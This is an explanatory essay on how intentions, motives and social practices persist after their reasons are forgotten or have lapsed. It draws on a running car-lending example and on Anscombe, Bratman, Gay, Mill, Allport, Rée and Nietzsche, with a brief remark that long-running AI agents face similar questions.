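# How intentions outlast the awareness of their reasons, in people and in artificial agents

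## What does it mean for an intention to outlive the memory of its reason?

An intention is a commitment to do something, now or later, and it normally settles the question of what to do. People adopt intentions for reasons, but an intention can keep guiding what a person does after she has forgotten the reason or the reason has stopped being true. Philosophers and psychologists study how this happens, whether it is rational, and whether such an intention still belongs to the person who acts on it. The same questions now arise for artificial agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps over hours or days, because they can lose the record of why they were doing something and keep doing it.

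Suppose Mara lends her car to a friend, who crashes it. Her insurance covers only her, so she pays for the damage and resolves never to lend the car again. Years later, a neighbour asks to borrow it for an afternoon. Mara's insurance now covers any driver, but she refuses at once. When the neighbour asks why, she can say only that she doesn't lend her car.

Mara's resolve is more than a wish. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, gives the example of catching the number 3 bus at 3:10. A person can rationally want both to catch the bus and to dawdle until 3:15, but she cannot rationally intend both if she knows that dawdling would make her miss it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, makes the same point with a day on which he would like both to play basketball and to finish a paper. He attributes the difference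 to planning, because intentions are parts of the plans people use to coordinate their conduct over time, and a plan with incompatible parts coordinates nothing. Malle and Knobe (2001) point out that English also has different verbs for desires (wish, hope, want) and intentions (decide, plan, intend). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) stresses that an intention is not just a person's strongest desire. Mara may badly want to help her neighbour and still be settled on refusing.

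"I won't lend the car" could also be a forecast. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes forecasts from expressions of intention by the justification the speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example of a student who says he is going to fail an exam. If he is predicting, he will offer evidence, such as having failed all the others in the class, but if he is expressing an intention, he will mention something that makes failing attractive, such as annoying his parents. Mara is harder to classify because she has forgotten why she refuses and can offer only "I never lend it", which is the kind of evidence that supports a forecast. Her refusal still expresses an intention. Speaks notes that an answer like "Because I always do what I want" works as evidence only if the speaker already has the intention. Mara's answer is of that type, because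 her past refusals are a good guide to the next one as a result of her being settled on refusing.

### Rationale, origin, means and end

The rationale of an intention is the agent's reasons for adopting it. Mara's reasons were that her policy did not cover other drivers and that she would therefore have to pay for another crash. The origin of an intention is the event or process by which the agent acquired it. Mara's intention originated in a decision, which *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality* (Cullity 2008) defines as the conscious formation of an intention. Other intentions come from instruction, upbringing or, in an AI system, training.

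The crash is part of the origin because it prompted the decision, but it is easy to mistake for the rationale. If Mara remembered only the crash, she might conclude that she refuses because her friends drive badly, and a change of insurance would then seem irrelevant to her. Or she might know that borrowers aren't covered but not know whether she worked the rule out herself or got it from her father.

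A rationale can be true when the agent adopts the intention and false later. Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, the consideration that guides the person who acts (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). When Mara made her decision, the gap in her cover was both. The new terms closed the gap when they took effect, so it no longer counted in favour of what she had decided to do. Her rationale lapsed on that date, whether or not she noticed. Other rationales are false from the beginning. Cullity imagines a doctor who convincingly tells a patient that a drug will cure him when it will kill him. The patient has a rationale for taking the drug but, in Cullity's usage, no reason to take it.

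For Mara, refusing to lend the car is a means of never again paying for someone else's crash. An end is something an agent wants for its own sake. Brozzo shows that being committed to an end is different from being committed to the means chosen for it. One person intends to go to a concert and chooses to get there by horse-drawn carriage. Another intends to go by horse-drawn carriage or not at all. If the carriage turns up, the two behave identically, and they act differently only if circumstances change. The new insurance policy is such a change. Mara can now lend the car if she is committed to avoiding the bill, but she will still refuse if her commitment has settled on refusing itself.

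For most of the year Mara does not think about lending the car, but she still intends not to. Her intention is then a standing one, and it becomes occurrent when a request activates it. Philosophers often take "occurrent" to mean "conscious". Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, rejects that account and proposes that occurrent states are active states. This fits Mara well, since her intention can be active just before she says no without her thinking of a rule. She also does not have to decide again. Brozzo argues that a single intention can last from planning through to action, and that it gains the force to move the agent when she realises it is time to act. An internalised intention is one that guides conduct without the agent working it out again from its rationale.

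### Four things an agent can lose

When people say they "forgot" an intention, they can mean any of four different losses. Mara could forget what she intends. She would then remember resolving something about the car after the crash, but not whether she had ruled out lending it to anyone or just to that one friend. She could also forget why she intends it, as she has when the neighbour asks.

She could also forget how she came by the intention, and psychologists have studied a version of this in the laboratory. Kazén, Baumann and Kuhl (2003) describe a method that Kuhl and Kazén devised in 1994 to simulate a working day in an office. Participants choose a third of a list of simple tasks, such as sorting the mail or typing a letter, to carry out later. The experimenter, playing the boss, assigns them another third, and the rest, neither chosen nor assigned, serve as a control. Researchers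 then look for cases where participants remember an assigned task as their own choice. In *Self-Infiltration*, Baumann and Kuhl (2003) report a tendency towards this error among people who have trouble coping with negative feelings, as their theory had led them to expect. The finding shows that people can mistake where a goal came from, but sorting mail is very different from keeping a resolution for years, so it doesn't show how often they make this mistake with goals that matter to them.

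Finally, Mara could stop knowing that she has the intention but still act on it. If asked whether she has a rule about lending, she would say that she decides each request separately, yet she has refused every one. If she had lost the intention itself, as happens when a person's memory for a commitment fails, she would have lent her neighbour the car.

An intention has outlived the memory of its reason when the agent still has the intention but no longer remembers the reason for it. She may or may not remember where it came from, and she may or may not know that she has a rule.

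### Remembered or forgotten, holding or lapsed

Whether Mara remembers her rationale is one matter and whether it still holds is another, so there are four positions she could be in.

| | The rationale still holds (the policy covers only Mara) | The rationale has lapsed (the policy covers any driver) |
|---|---|---|
| Mara remembers the rationale | She refuses and explains that a borrower would have no insurance. | She refuses out of custom, but she can see that the new policy bears on her rule and can drop it. |
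| Mara has forgotten the rationale | She refuses and cannot say why. The refusal still protects her. | She refuses and cannot say why. The refusal protects her from nothing, and she has no cue to think again. |

The risky position is the one at the bottom right. To drop a rule because its reason no longer holds, a person has to connect a new fact with that reason. If Mara remembers why she doesn't lend her car, she can see that a letter from her insurer announcing cover for any driver bears on her rule. She may be busy and miss the connection, but she would see it with a moment's thought. If she has forgotten the reason, she can read the same letter with full attention and learn nothing about whether to lend her car. She goes on turning people down, losing some goodwill, for protection she already has. She is unlikely to discover this from experience, because refusing prevents the events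 that would show her the rule is unnecessary, such as a borrower's accident that the insurer pays for.

Once people form an intention, they tend not to reconsider the question it settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the concern that this resistance to reconsideration could make people insensitive to changing moral reasons. A person who remembers why she formed an intention can leave the question closed and still recognise the kind of news that ought to reopen it. Forgetting the reason adds to the danger because she no longer knows what to look out for.

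Forgetting a reason is not a fault in itself. Someone who learned never to mix two cleaning products, and has since forgotten the chemistry, is as safe as a chemist would be. Many household and workplace rules seem to be like this, and a person who keeps only the conclusion has less to remember. But Mara cannot tell from her own state of mind whether her forgotten reason still holds. That depends on the wording of her insurance policy, and she is equally sure of her refusal, and equally unable to defend it, either way.

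The order of events also matters, because Mara has a chance to notice the policy change only if it happens while she still remembers her reason. Forgetting can also be partial, and a dim sense that the rule had "something to do with insurance" would be enough to interest her in the insurer's letter. A lapsed rationale doesn't show that refusing is wrong, since Mara might have other good grounds for keeping the car at home. The table leaves these out because it sorts her intention only by the rationale on which she adopted it.

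### Being able to say why

Being aware of a reason here means being able to report it correctly when asked why. This ability is separate from conscious experience. A driver who brakes at a red light usually isn't thinking about collisions, but she could state the reason instantly. Mara may feel vivid conviction as she refuses and still be unable to give a reason. On a view in the tradition of Anscombe, acting for a reason involves knowing an explanation of one's action that cites the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such knowledge need not involve conscious belief. Because awareness is defined here by what an agent can report, an investigator can put the same questions to an AI system without first settling whether it experiences anything.

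If, as that view holds, acting for a reason requires knowing the reason, then Mara no longer refuses because of the insurance, even though the insurance is why she came to refuse. Speaks doubts that intentional action requires this kind of knowledge and cites self-deception, in which a person can have false beliefs about why she acts and still act intentionally. Anscombe herself allows that "I don't know why I did it" can answer the question "Why?" without showing that the question was out of place. Mara's refusal can therefore count as intentional even though she has forgotten her reason for it. The dispute is over whether she still acts for that reason.

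Two tests help apply these distinctions. The first is whether the agent would keep the intention after learning that its rationale is false. Suppose Mara's sister, who remembers the crash, tells her, "You stopped lending the car because nobody else was insured, and now everybody is." If Mara then lends the car, her intention depended on its rationale all along, even while she couldn't name it. If she still refuses, and has no other reason to, the intention is self-sustaining, meaning it would persist even if she no longer believed or remembered its rationale.

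This test is partly rooted in Anscombe's account. On her view, a person who does one thing so that another will happen must treat the admission "But if I do this, that won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. Mara's case is slightly different, because refusing would not cause her to be billed but has merely become unnecessary. The same reasoning still applies. Once she grants that her refusal makes no difference to the bill, she cannot go on refusing in order to avoid it. She must stop refusing, refuse for some other reason, or refuse for no reason.

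Her first response to her sister may be misleading. She might say that she needs the car at short notice, and it would take some care to find out whether she already had this reason or came up with it on the spot. Or she might agree to drop the rule, then say no by reflex the next time the neighbour rings the bell. Her response to the neighbour is better evidence than her answer to her sister.

The second test is whether the agent can say what the rationale was. An agent fails if it gives no answer or a confident wrong one, so whoever applies the test needs an independent record of the original reason, such as the sister's memory or a letter Mara wrote at the time. An agent can do well on one test and badly on the other. Mara cannot say why she refuses to lend her car, but she might lend it within a minute of hearing the original reason. Another owner with the same history could recite all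 of it, agree that her policy now covers everyone, and still refuse to lend her car.

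## How can something wanted as a means come to be wanted for itself?

Some owners would keep refusing to lend a car even after agreeing that their reason for refusing no longer holds. Perhaps they first kept the car at home as a means of avoiding a bill, and keeping it there has since become an end in itself. British philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained such changes by association, the tendency of ideas and feelings that have often occurred together to evoke one another. Later psychologists offered other explanations. It can be hard to tell whether a person has acquired a new end or is serving an old one without noticing.

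### Gay's resting places

John Gay, an English clergyman (not the poet), published an early version of the associationist account in 1731, in a dissertation on virtue that prefaced a translated Latin treatise on the problem of evil (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*). Lustila (2018) argues in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* that Gay was the first modern philosopher to make universal happiness the aim of moral action. But Gay also believed that each person ultimately pursues only his own happiness, so he had to explain why anyone cares about virtue.

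Albee's *A History of English Utilitarianism* quotes Gay's argument at length. People approve of whatever they think will bring them pleasure, but they usually aim at something more immediate. A beau dresses to please, and a student studies to know. Gay calls these inferior ends and happiness the ultimate one. It makes sense to ask the student why he wants knowledge, but asking why he wants happiness is only asking what the words mean.

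Gay then raises an objection to his own view that happiness is people's real end. An end can't be someone's motive unless he knows of it, yet most people approve of virtue at once, apparently without thinking of their own interest. Francis Hutcheson had taken this as evidence of an inborn moral sense.

According to Gay, people checking a proposition rarely trace it back to axioms. They stop once they see that it follows from something they already accept. In the same way, people deciding what to do stop once they see that an action serves some familiar means to happiness. Gay calls these stopping points "resting places". People rely on them so often that they forget why they first adopted them, and then take them for principles in their own right. Gay argues that valuing something without remembering why doesn't prove an inborn sense for it, since by that reasoning people would also have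 a "pecuniary sense" for money.

Money is also his example of how the attachment forms. A person first values money for what it will buy. He experiences money and pleasure together so often that the mere thought of money becomes pleasant, and eventually he can no longer separate the two. He may end up pursuing only money, as a miser does.

Gay runs together two processes that have different consequences. A person who has merely stopped short in his reasoning still has happiness as his end. Remind him of it, show him that the resting place no longer leads there, and he should move on. A miser needs no reminding. He knows perfectly well what money is for, and he hoards it anyway because he enjoys having it. So forgetting may explain why people mistake an acquired end for an inborn one, but it isn't needed to explain why they are attached to it. (Nietzsche later doubted that people could forget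 a usefulness they met with every day.)

Gay also saw that people can pick up an attachment without the history behind it. They copy those they admire, and a son often takes on his father's vices and political party. Such a son has no forgotten reason to recover, because only his father ever had one. Albee thinks this observation threatened Gay's theory, since a tendency to imitate looks like an instinct and Gay wanted to explain such attachments by association alone.

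David Hartley gave the theory a physical basis in his *Observations on Man* (1749). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* describes association as first a process in the nervous system that generates ideas, and only then a psychological process. Hartley thus offered a cause for the link that Gay had described, though nobody at the time could observe that cause.

### Mill on money and virtue

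John Stuart Mill needed the same mechanism to defend utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he tries to show that happiness, meaning pleasure and freedom from pain, is the only thing people desire as an end. He grants that people also desire virtue and money, sometimes for their own sake, but argues that these were once means to happiness and have become parts of it.

John Stuart Mill writes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. But the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while a person's desires for the things it buys are declining. If a man wanted money only as a means, he should want it less as he lost interest in food, travel and fine clothes. If he wants it more, he must want it for some other reason.

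Mill also suggests that a means is more likely to come to be wanted for itself if it serves many desires. Money, power and fame help people get almost anything else they want, so each becomes associated with all of those desires. This would explain why more people hoard money than bus tickets, which help with only one journey, but it doesn't explain why most people who use money never become misers.

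Gay had described people as mistaking means for ends. Mill thinks means really do become ends, and he mostly welcomes this, because life would offer few sources of happiness if people could enjoy only what they enjoyed at birth. He wants them to love virtue for itself, even when it does no good in a particular case, because unlike the love of money or power, which often makes people harmful to their neighbours, the love of virtue makes them a blessing.

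Moore scorns the phrase "part of happiness" in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), asking how coins could be part of a pleasant feeling when they aren't in anybody's mind. He accuses Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's own theory rests. Skorupski gives a kinder reading in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005). A generous woman wants to give a present because she enjoys giving, but she wants the giving itself and isn't using it to get a pleasant feeling.

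Moore is right about the wording, since a coin is not part of a feeling, but Skorupski's reading makes the psychological claim defensible. It also implies that if she no longer took pleasure in giving, or in the prospect of it, she should stop wanting to give, which could be tested.

### Wanting a thing because one wills it

In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill describes how a person who begins by acting to gain some pleasure or avoid some pain comes to want the act without thinking of what it brings. Mill allows that the person may still be moved by pleasure, now the pleasure of the act itself. But he argues that once the person has grown used to willing the act because it is pleasant, the person may go on willing it after the pleasure has gone, and perhaps after he has stopped expecting any. Mill's examples are people who keep up harmful excesses they no longer enjoy, and the moral hero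 who perseveres even though his suffering outweighs his satisfaction in doing right.

Mill calls a habit of willing a "purpose". He thinks people have a confirmed character only when their purposes no longer depend on the pleasures and pains that first produced them. Such a purpose is an internalised, self-sustaining intention.

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill adds that when a purpose has become habitual, we often desire a thing only because we will it. Usually the desire comes first. A woman wants to be fit, for example, so she decides to run every morning. Ten years later she may have no particular wish to be fitter and no great love of running, yet when ice keeps her indoors she is restless and wants to be out. Her settled purpose now produces the desire. If she gave up the purpose, the desire would probably fade within weeks, whereas someone who loved running would go on missing it.

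Habit can take over in this way without the person noticing until afterwards. It can overrule what he would prefer on reflection, as in people with a harmful indulgence, or carry out what he generally intends, as in a person of settled virtue. Mill calls will "the child of desire" and says it leaves desire's control only to come under habit's.

Mill's two books are not fully consistent. In *Utilitarianism* he calls it impossible to desire anything except in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is. In the *Logic* he writes that people continue to desire an action after they have stopped finding pleasure in it, or perhaps even expecting any. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to use "desire" only for likings and accept that purposes can move people without it. Skorupski reads Mill along these lines, and credits him with recognising that people can act from a habit of willing, without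 any inclination.

A larger difficulty is that the same process makes both the hero and the drunkard persist. Mill values fixed purposes because people need to rely on one another's conduct and on their own, but he says that such a state of will is only a means to good. As Skorupski points out, Mill does not explain what it would be for reason to inform a purpose. This omission is serious when a rule's rationale has lapsed. Mill's account of habit can explain why Mara still refuses years later, but not how a letter from her insurer could lead her to stop refusing.

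### New motives from unplanned effects

In 1886 the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt described a different route, which he called the heterogony of ends. Acting for one purpose often has unintended effects, and these can supply new motives. A man goes to an exhibition to spend the evening with a friend, sees a painting there and wants to buy it. For Gay and Mill, the person wants the same object throughout, first as a means and later as an end. In Wundt's kind of case, the person comes to want something else, and may keep the old motive too. Mara's refusals could work like this. Because the car is always in the drive, she might start driving to the coast on impulse, which would give her a new reason to keep it at home.

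### Allport's functional autonomy

Many psychologists of the early twentieth century traced every adult motive back to a few universal instincts or needs. William McDougall, for example, traced a bric-a-brac collector's enthusiasm to the parental instinct, which he also credited to the philanthropist and the mother. The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought this approach failed to explain actual people. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) proposes that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then operate independently of them, keeping only a historical connection, much as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it.

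His best-known example is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea more strongly as the years pass. A musician who began to practice seriously because someone sneered at his playing now loves his instrument more than anything. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a careless job even when careful work costs him money.

Allport says only that the sailor "may have" come to love the sea in this way. The sea could also have given him more than wages, such as friends and a life away from home. If he is now a banker who misses the company of a crew, he still wants something he always wanted. Allport is more careful with the case of a mother who never wanted her son. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, and perhaps because she hopes for support in old age. Years later, those motives are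 gone. The neighbours criticise her for indulging him, the law no longer requires her to care for him, and he drains her savings, but she remains devoted to him. Even so, McDougall could reply that caring for him eventually awakened her parental instinct.

Allport also cites experiments. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often went on performing it when they were full. Other rats kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after they had learned a short, easy one. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears to make them scratch and clean. A month after the experiment began, he found no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. In industry, workers who had sped up for a special incentive kept up the faster pace after the incentive ended.

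This is good evidence that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but weaker evidence that the behaviour comes to be wanted for itself. A rat that goes on cleaning a healthy ear may not want anything from doing so. Later experiments on habit were designed to test whether an animal that keeps doing something wants anything from it.

Robert Woodworth, the psychologist from whom Allport took part of his theory, held that "mechanisms", the activities through which people satisfy a drive, can become drives themselves. McDougall had already asked Woodworth why, if this were so, skills don't become stronger motives as people perfect them. Adults walk and dress with great skill, but nearly always for some further reason.

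Allport accepts that this counts against Woodworth's wording, but replies that only unfinished activities motivate people. Someone learning to drive is eager to practice, but once she has mastered it she uses the car to get places. A scholar or craftsman never reaches the end of the work, so the interest can last a lifetime. Allport supports this with studies in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and returned to them even against opposition.

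The reply gives his theory a mechanism but weakens some of his evidence. The rats' cleaning movements and long detours look like settled habits, which on this account should have little driving force. The reply also conflicts with Mill's view that purposes become more dependable as they become more habitual.

Behaviourists explained the sailor and the musician differently, holding that stray features of a setting become conditioned stimuli. An angler who has always fished on warm June days may feel like fishing whenever the thermometer in his city home climbs. Allport replies that this account makes the person too passive. Someone with a strong interest in art notices and remembers more of the art news in a newspaper, so the interest helps select what he responds to. Conditioning by chance cues also fails to explain why an aroused motive persists despite obstacles.

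### Does the name explain anything?

Calling the banker's love of the sea "functionally autonomous" may only restate the fact that he misses it although he no longer needs a sailor's wages. Used that way, the term doesn't explain why his longing persists, or why another sailor came ashore and never thought of the sea again.

The theory does deny something specific, that the old motive still drives the new one. If it did, satisfying the old motive or becoming aware of it should weaken the conduct, and Allport predicts that often neither will. He cites the writer William Ellery Leonard, who traced an intense phobia back to a childhood fright from a locomotive but remained afraid after he could explain how the fear began. One autobiography cannot establish how often this happens, but it is the right sort of evidence. Allport's point about unfinished activities adds a limited positive claim.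 It fits the scholar well but the phobia badly, since a frightened person isn't trying to complete anything.

Allport gives a reason to stop assuming that a motive's origin reveals what sustains it now, but he does not give a general explanation of how means become ends. Mill's account is more detailed because he distinguishes an activity that a person has come to enjoy from one that continues after the enjoyment has gone.

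### Telling a new end from an unnoticed means

The most informative test is to satisfy the suspected old end in some other way, make sure the person knows it, and see whether the conduct changes. Suppose a miser who may be hoarding out of an unrecognised fear of poverty is given a secure income for life. If after a reasonable time he relaxes and starts to spend, money was still a means to safety. If he saves as hard as ever, he was probably not saving for safety.

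He might still be saving only out of habit. We could test this by blocking his usual way of saving. If he wants money for itself, he will look for another bank or another investment, but if he is only used to walking to the same counter every Friday, he may stop. If he keeps accumulating money by whatever means he can find, though neither having it nor getting it pleases him any longer, he has what Mill calls a purpose.

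No single result rules out every hidden end, because a sceptic can always suggest that the miser wants money for the sake of something else, such as status or a dead father's approval. The suggestion deserves attention if the sceptic says beforehand what would satisfy that end and how the miser would then behave. If he revises it each time a prediction fails, he is no longer offering evidence that the old end survives.

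Mara's case has several possible outcomes. Suppose her sister has told her that her original reason has lapsed, and the neighbour asks to swap his small hatchback for her estate car for an afternoon so he can move a sofa. If she agrees, she was probably keeping her car at home to have transport at short notice. Keeping it there would then be an ordinary means, though she may never have thought of it as one.

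If she turns down the swap, he could ask again by letter and give her a week to think. If she then agrees, after years of refusing on the doorstep, her refusals were mostly habit. But she might refuse by letter too, decline a well-paid car-sharing scheme and rent a garage so that nobody asks. She would then be finding new ways to keep the car to herself, as people do with something they want for its own sake.

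Gay and Mill could explain how her desire changed. After the crash, each refusal brought some relief at avoiding a risk, and over the years she came to associate that relief with the sight of the car in the drive. Allport's point about unfinished activities fits less well, because saying no isn't something she could be trying to perfect. It would fit if she had started restoring the car.

If Mara enjoys having the car to herself, she has a current reason for refusing and could tell the neighbour what it is. But if she gets no pleasure from it and refuses only because refusing has become her purpose, she still loses her neighbour's goodwill and gains only a reliable rule.

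## Does forgetting a purpose explain why a practice survives it?

Mara lost track of a reason that had once been her own. Communities, too, keep up practices, often when nobody in them can say what the practices are for. In 1877 the German philosopher Paul Rée proposed that morality itself is such a practice. He thought people praise unselfish acts as good in themselves only because they have forgotten that their ancestors praised such acts as useful. His friend Friedrich Nietzsche at first agreed but ten years later called the idea absurd.

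### Rée's hypothesis

In *The Origin of the Moral Sensations*, Rée asks why people act unselfishly and why they call it good. Paul Loeb explains in a review of Robin Small's *Nietzsche and Rée* that Rée followed Darwin on the first question. A tribe whose members readily help one another and risk their lives for the group will tend to defeat its rivals, so such behaviour spreads. But an animal can be helpful without having any idea that helpfulness is good. Small credits Rée with noticing that Darwin had not explained where that idea comes from.

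In Rée's explanation, as Nietzsche summarises it in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), the people who gained from unselfish acts praised them because they were useful. The praise became a habit, and people eventually forgot how it had begun. Because everyone had always called such acts good, people felt that the acts were good in themselves.

Millgram (2007), in *Who Was Nietzsche's Genealogist?*, points out that Rée quotes Mill enthusiastically on the laws of association. Mill saw no mistake in people coming to want virtue for itself, but Rée did. Rée thought people wrongly believe that unselfish acts are good in themselves, and presumably they would not believe this if they remembered how praise for such acts began.

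Nietzsche and Rée worked side by side in Sorrento in the autumn of 1876, and Nietzsche's next book, *Human, All Too Human* (1878), contains a version of the hypothesis. In section 92, he argues that justice began as a self-interested exchange between parties of about equal strength. Neither could expect to gain from a fight, so they bargained, and each got what it valued more. People later forgot the motive, and for thousands of years they taught their children to admire and copy just acts, until the acts looked selfless. Nietzsche adds that the world would look much less moral if people didn't forget.

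Nietzsche returned to the idea in section 40 of *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880). Acts that once served the common advantage continue, he writes, because people fear or revere whoever demands them, have seen them done since childhood, see that they please everyone around, or are vain and like praise. People call the acts moral once they have forgotten that the basic motive was usefulness. On this account, fear, reverence, habit, kindness and vanity keep people acting, and forgetting changes only what they think of the acts.

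Nietzsche gives rights a similar history in the same book. People make an agreement that suits them at the time and then can't be bothered to renew it, so they carry on as if they had. Eventually nobody remembers the agreement, and everyone believes the right is sacred. But the right had already outlasted the agreement, through inertia, before anyone forgot the agreement.

### Could people forget something they see every day?

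In the *Genealogy* Nietzsche says that he had rejected Rée's book from the start, "proposition by proposition, conclusion by conclusion". Loeb advises readers not to trust him on this. But by 1887 Nietzsche did have two objections. The first is historical. He argues that the nobles of early societies used "good" to describe themselves, so the word did not originally refer to unselfishness. The second is psychological, and it would count against Rée even if Rée's history were right.

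Nietzsche doubts that anyone could forget that unselfish acts are useful. People forget what drops out of their experience, but people in every period have benefited from these acts daily, so they should have grown more aware of their usefulness. He finds the English philosopher Herbert Spencer more reasonable. On Spencer's theory, as Nietzsche reports it, "good" means essentially the same as "useful", and moral judgements sum up what people have always found to help or harm them. Nietzsche thinks Spencer is wrong too, but allows that his theory is psychologically possible, since it doesn't require anyone to forget anything.

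The objection confuses forgetting how the praise of kindness originated with forgetting that kindness is useful. Rée's claim, in Nietzsche's own wording, is that people forgot the origin. They could do that and still know that kindness is useful, just as a commuter can notice every morning that a road is quick without knowing whether anyone built it for speed. Nietzsche himself insists on this distinction in the book's second essay, *"Guilt," "Bad Conscience," and the Like*, where he writes that understanding what a custom is good for is not the same as understanding how it arose. He could still reply that people who see the use of kindness every day have an obvious explanation for praising it, and so have little temptation to think it good for no further reason. That makes Rée's account less likely, but not absurd.

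The objection also depends on the practice having stayed useful. Nietzsche considers whether the usefulness might have ceased, and answers only that in the case of unselfish acts it did not. Other practices do stop being useful. The gap in Mara's insurance closed on a particular date, and nothing in her daily life since then would remind her of the gap. Spencer's theory handles such cases badly, because if a judgement sums up people's experience of what is useful, it ought to weaken once the usefulness ends. A few years of new experience might, however, count for little against centuries of earlier experience.

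Some practices are useful without anyone seeing it. Suppose the people of a village boil the water from their pump because cholera once killed many of their ancestors. Nobody gets cholera while they keep boiling it, but nobody would get it from clean water either, so they can't see from day to day that the boiling protects them. They could forget its purpose within a few generations, and if the council then piped clean water to the same pump, they might well go on boiling it. Nietzsche's objection works against the claim that people forget a benefit they can see and still receive, such as a neighbour's help with the harvest, but not against the claim that they forget the point of a precaution such as Mara's rule.

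Nietzsche's own history of morality requires people to forget a great deal. He holds that ancient priests invented a morality for the powerless, in which their masters were evil and would suffer in hell. Millgram, building on points by Rüdiger Bittner and Brian Leiter, observes that an imaginary revenge can satisfy only people who have forgotten that they made it up. The masters must also have forgotten their good reasons to distrust the priests before they could believe them. Leiter replies to Bittner that the powerless could have invented hell unconsciously, and so had nothing to forget. Millgram thinks Nietzsche contradicts himself on purpose, to portray an absent-minded intellectual. On either reading, the *Genealogy* gives little support to a general claim that such forgetting is impossible.

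### A practice can change its purpose

In the second essay Nietzsche offers another explanation of why practices survive. He complains that historians of morality find some purpose that punishment serves, such as revenge or deterrence, and assume that people invented punishment for it. Rée had done this with deterrence. Nietzsche replies that how a thing came to exist and what people now use it for are separate questions.

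Nietzsche distinguishes the procedure of punishment, which is fairly stable, from its purposes, which keep changing. He supposes that the procedure is older than its use as punishment, and that those with power over it have repeatedly put it to new uses. His list of eleven uses, which he calls incomplete, includes making an offender harmless, compensating the victim, frightening others, celebrating the defeat of an enemy and fixing a lesson in the memory of onlookers.

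If Nietzsche is right, a practice can outlast its first purpose because people have found another for it, without anyone having to forget the first. He adds that each new use obscures or wipes out the old meaning, so people forget the old purpose as a result of the change. This resembles Wundt's idea that the unplanned effects of an action supply new motives, but Nietzsche applies it to institutions and sees a struggle for power behind every change of use. One can accept his distinction between origin and purpose without accepting his claim about power.

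The distinction limits what people can learn by rediscovering a forgotten reason. If the villagers found an old letter about cholera, they would know why their ancestors boiled the water, but not what boiling does for them now. It might remove some other contaminant, or they might meet to talk around the communal kettle. But a practice's original and present purposes are often the same. Most people who bought a smoke alarm to detect smoke still use it for that.

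### Keeping the will and losing the reason

The second essay opens by discussing promising. Nietzsche describes forgetting as an active power, not just inertia. He says it keeps most experiences out of consciousness, much as people digest food without attending to it, and so leaves room for new things and for planning. He compares a person who lacked this power to someone with chronic indigestion, unable to finish with anything.

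Promising needs a power that opposes forgetting. Nietzsche calls this power a memory of the will. Someone who makes a promise actively goes on willing what she once willed, so any number of new events and decisions can come between "I will" and the act without breaking the connection.

This is a memory of what she willed, and Nietzsche does not say it includes her reasons. A promise is useful to other people largely because it holds even when the promiser's reasons have changed. Forgetting and this kind of memory could together produce someone like Mara, who remembers "I will not lend the car" but has forgotten that insurance was the reason.

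Nietzsche's account of how people first acquired such a memory fits this reading. He claims that early societies used stoning, flaying and other cruelties to fix five or six "I will nots" in people's minds. A spectator at a flaying would remember what was forbidden even if no one had told him why. The history is conjecture, and Millgram notes the difficulty that pain can train only a creature that already remembers pain.

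### What forgetting contributes

When people keep up a practice after its purpose has lapsed and been forgotten, the forgetting may have made the practice independent of its purpose. Rée takes this view of unselfish acts. It would be true of the villagers if they forgot about cholera, could not explain why they boiled their water, and so concluded that unboiled water was unholy.

People can also forget a purpose because the practice no longer depends on it. Allport's musician now loves his instrument and doesn't need to remember the sneer that made him practise. If the villagers came to enjoy their evenings around the kettle, they would have another reason to gather there and might stop telling their children about cholera.

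Or forgetting may only remove a check on the practice. Suppose the villagers boil water out of habit and social pressure, and don't value boiling for its own sake. While they remember that boiling was meant to prevent cholera, news of a clean supply gives them a reason to stop. Once they have forgotten, they no longer see what the news has to do with boiling, so they carry on.

An investigator could distinguish these cases by finding out what happened first and by telling the villagers about both the cholera and the clean supply.

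| What forgetting does | Order of events | Likely response to being told |
|---|---|---|
| Causes independence | The villagers forget, then decide that unboiled water is unholy. | They begin to doubt that it is unholy, and many stop boiling. |
| Results from independence | They come to enjoy the gathering, then forget. | They go on gathering. |
| Removes a check | They boil from habit and forget why, without coming to value boiling for itself. | They stop, perhaps after a few lapses. |

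How people respond to a reminder of a practice's purpose may not be enough to show whether forgetting explains its survival. A belief that people first adopted because they had forgotten the purpose can gain other support, for instance from priests who earn a living by it, and a reminder may then fail to change it. Villagers who do stop boiling their water may have given up either a belief or a habit. To tell which, the investigator would need to have asked them beforehand what they thought was wrong with unboiled water.

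If Mara lends her car soon after her sister explains about the insurance, forgetting had only removed a check.

### Purposes lost between people

The youngest villagers never forgot about cholera, because nobody had told them about it. Gay's example of a son who takes on his father's political party is similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, argues that purposes are mostly lost this way, between one person and another. In *Lost Purposes* (2007) he gives the example of someone who opens her car door to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. If the shop has none, she doesn't stand in the car park opening and slamming the door. Yudkowsky says he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. But a large organisation might pay an employee for each car door he opens, because it can count doors, and he would keep opening them whether or not anyone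 got chocolate.

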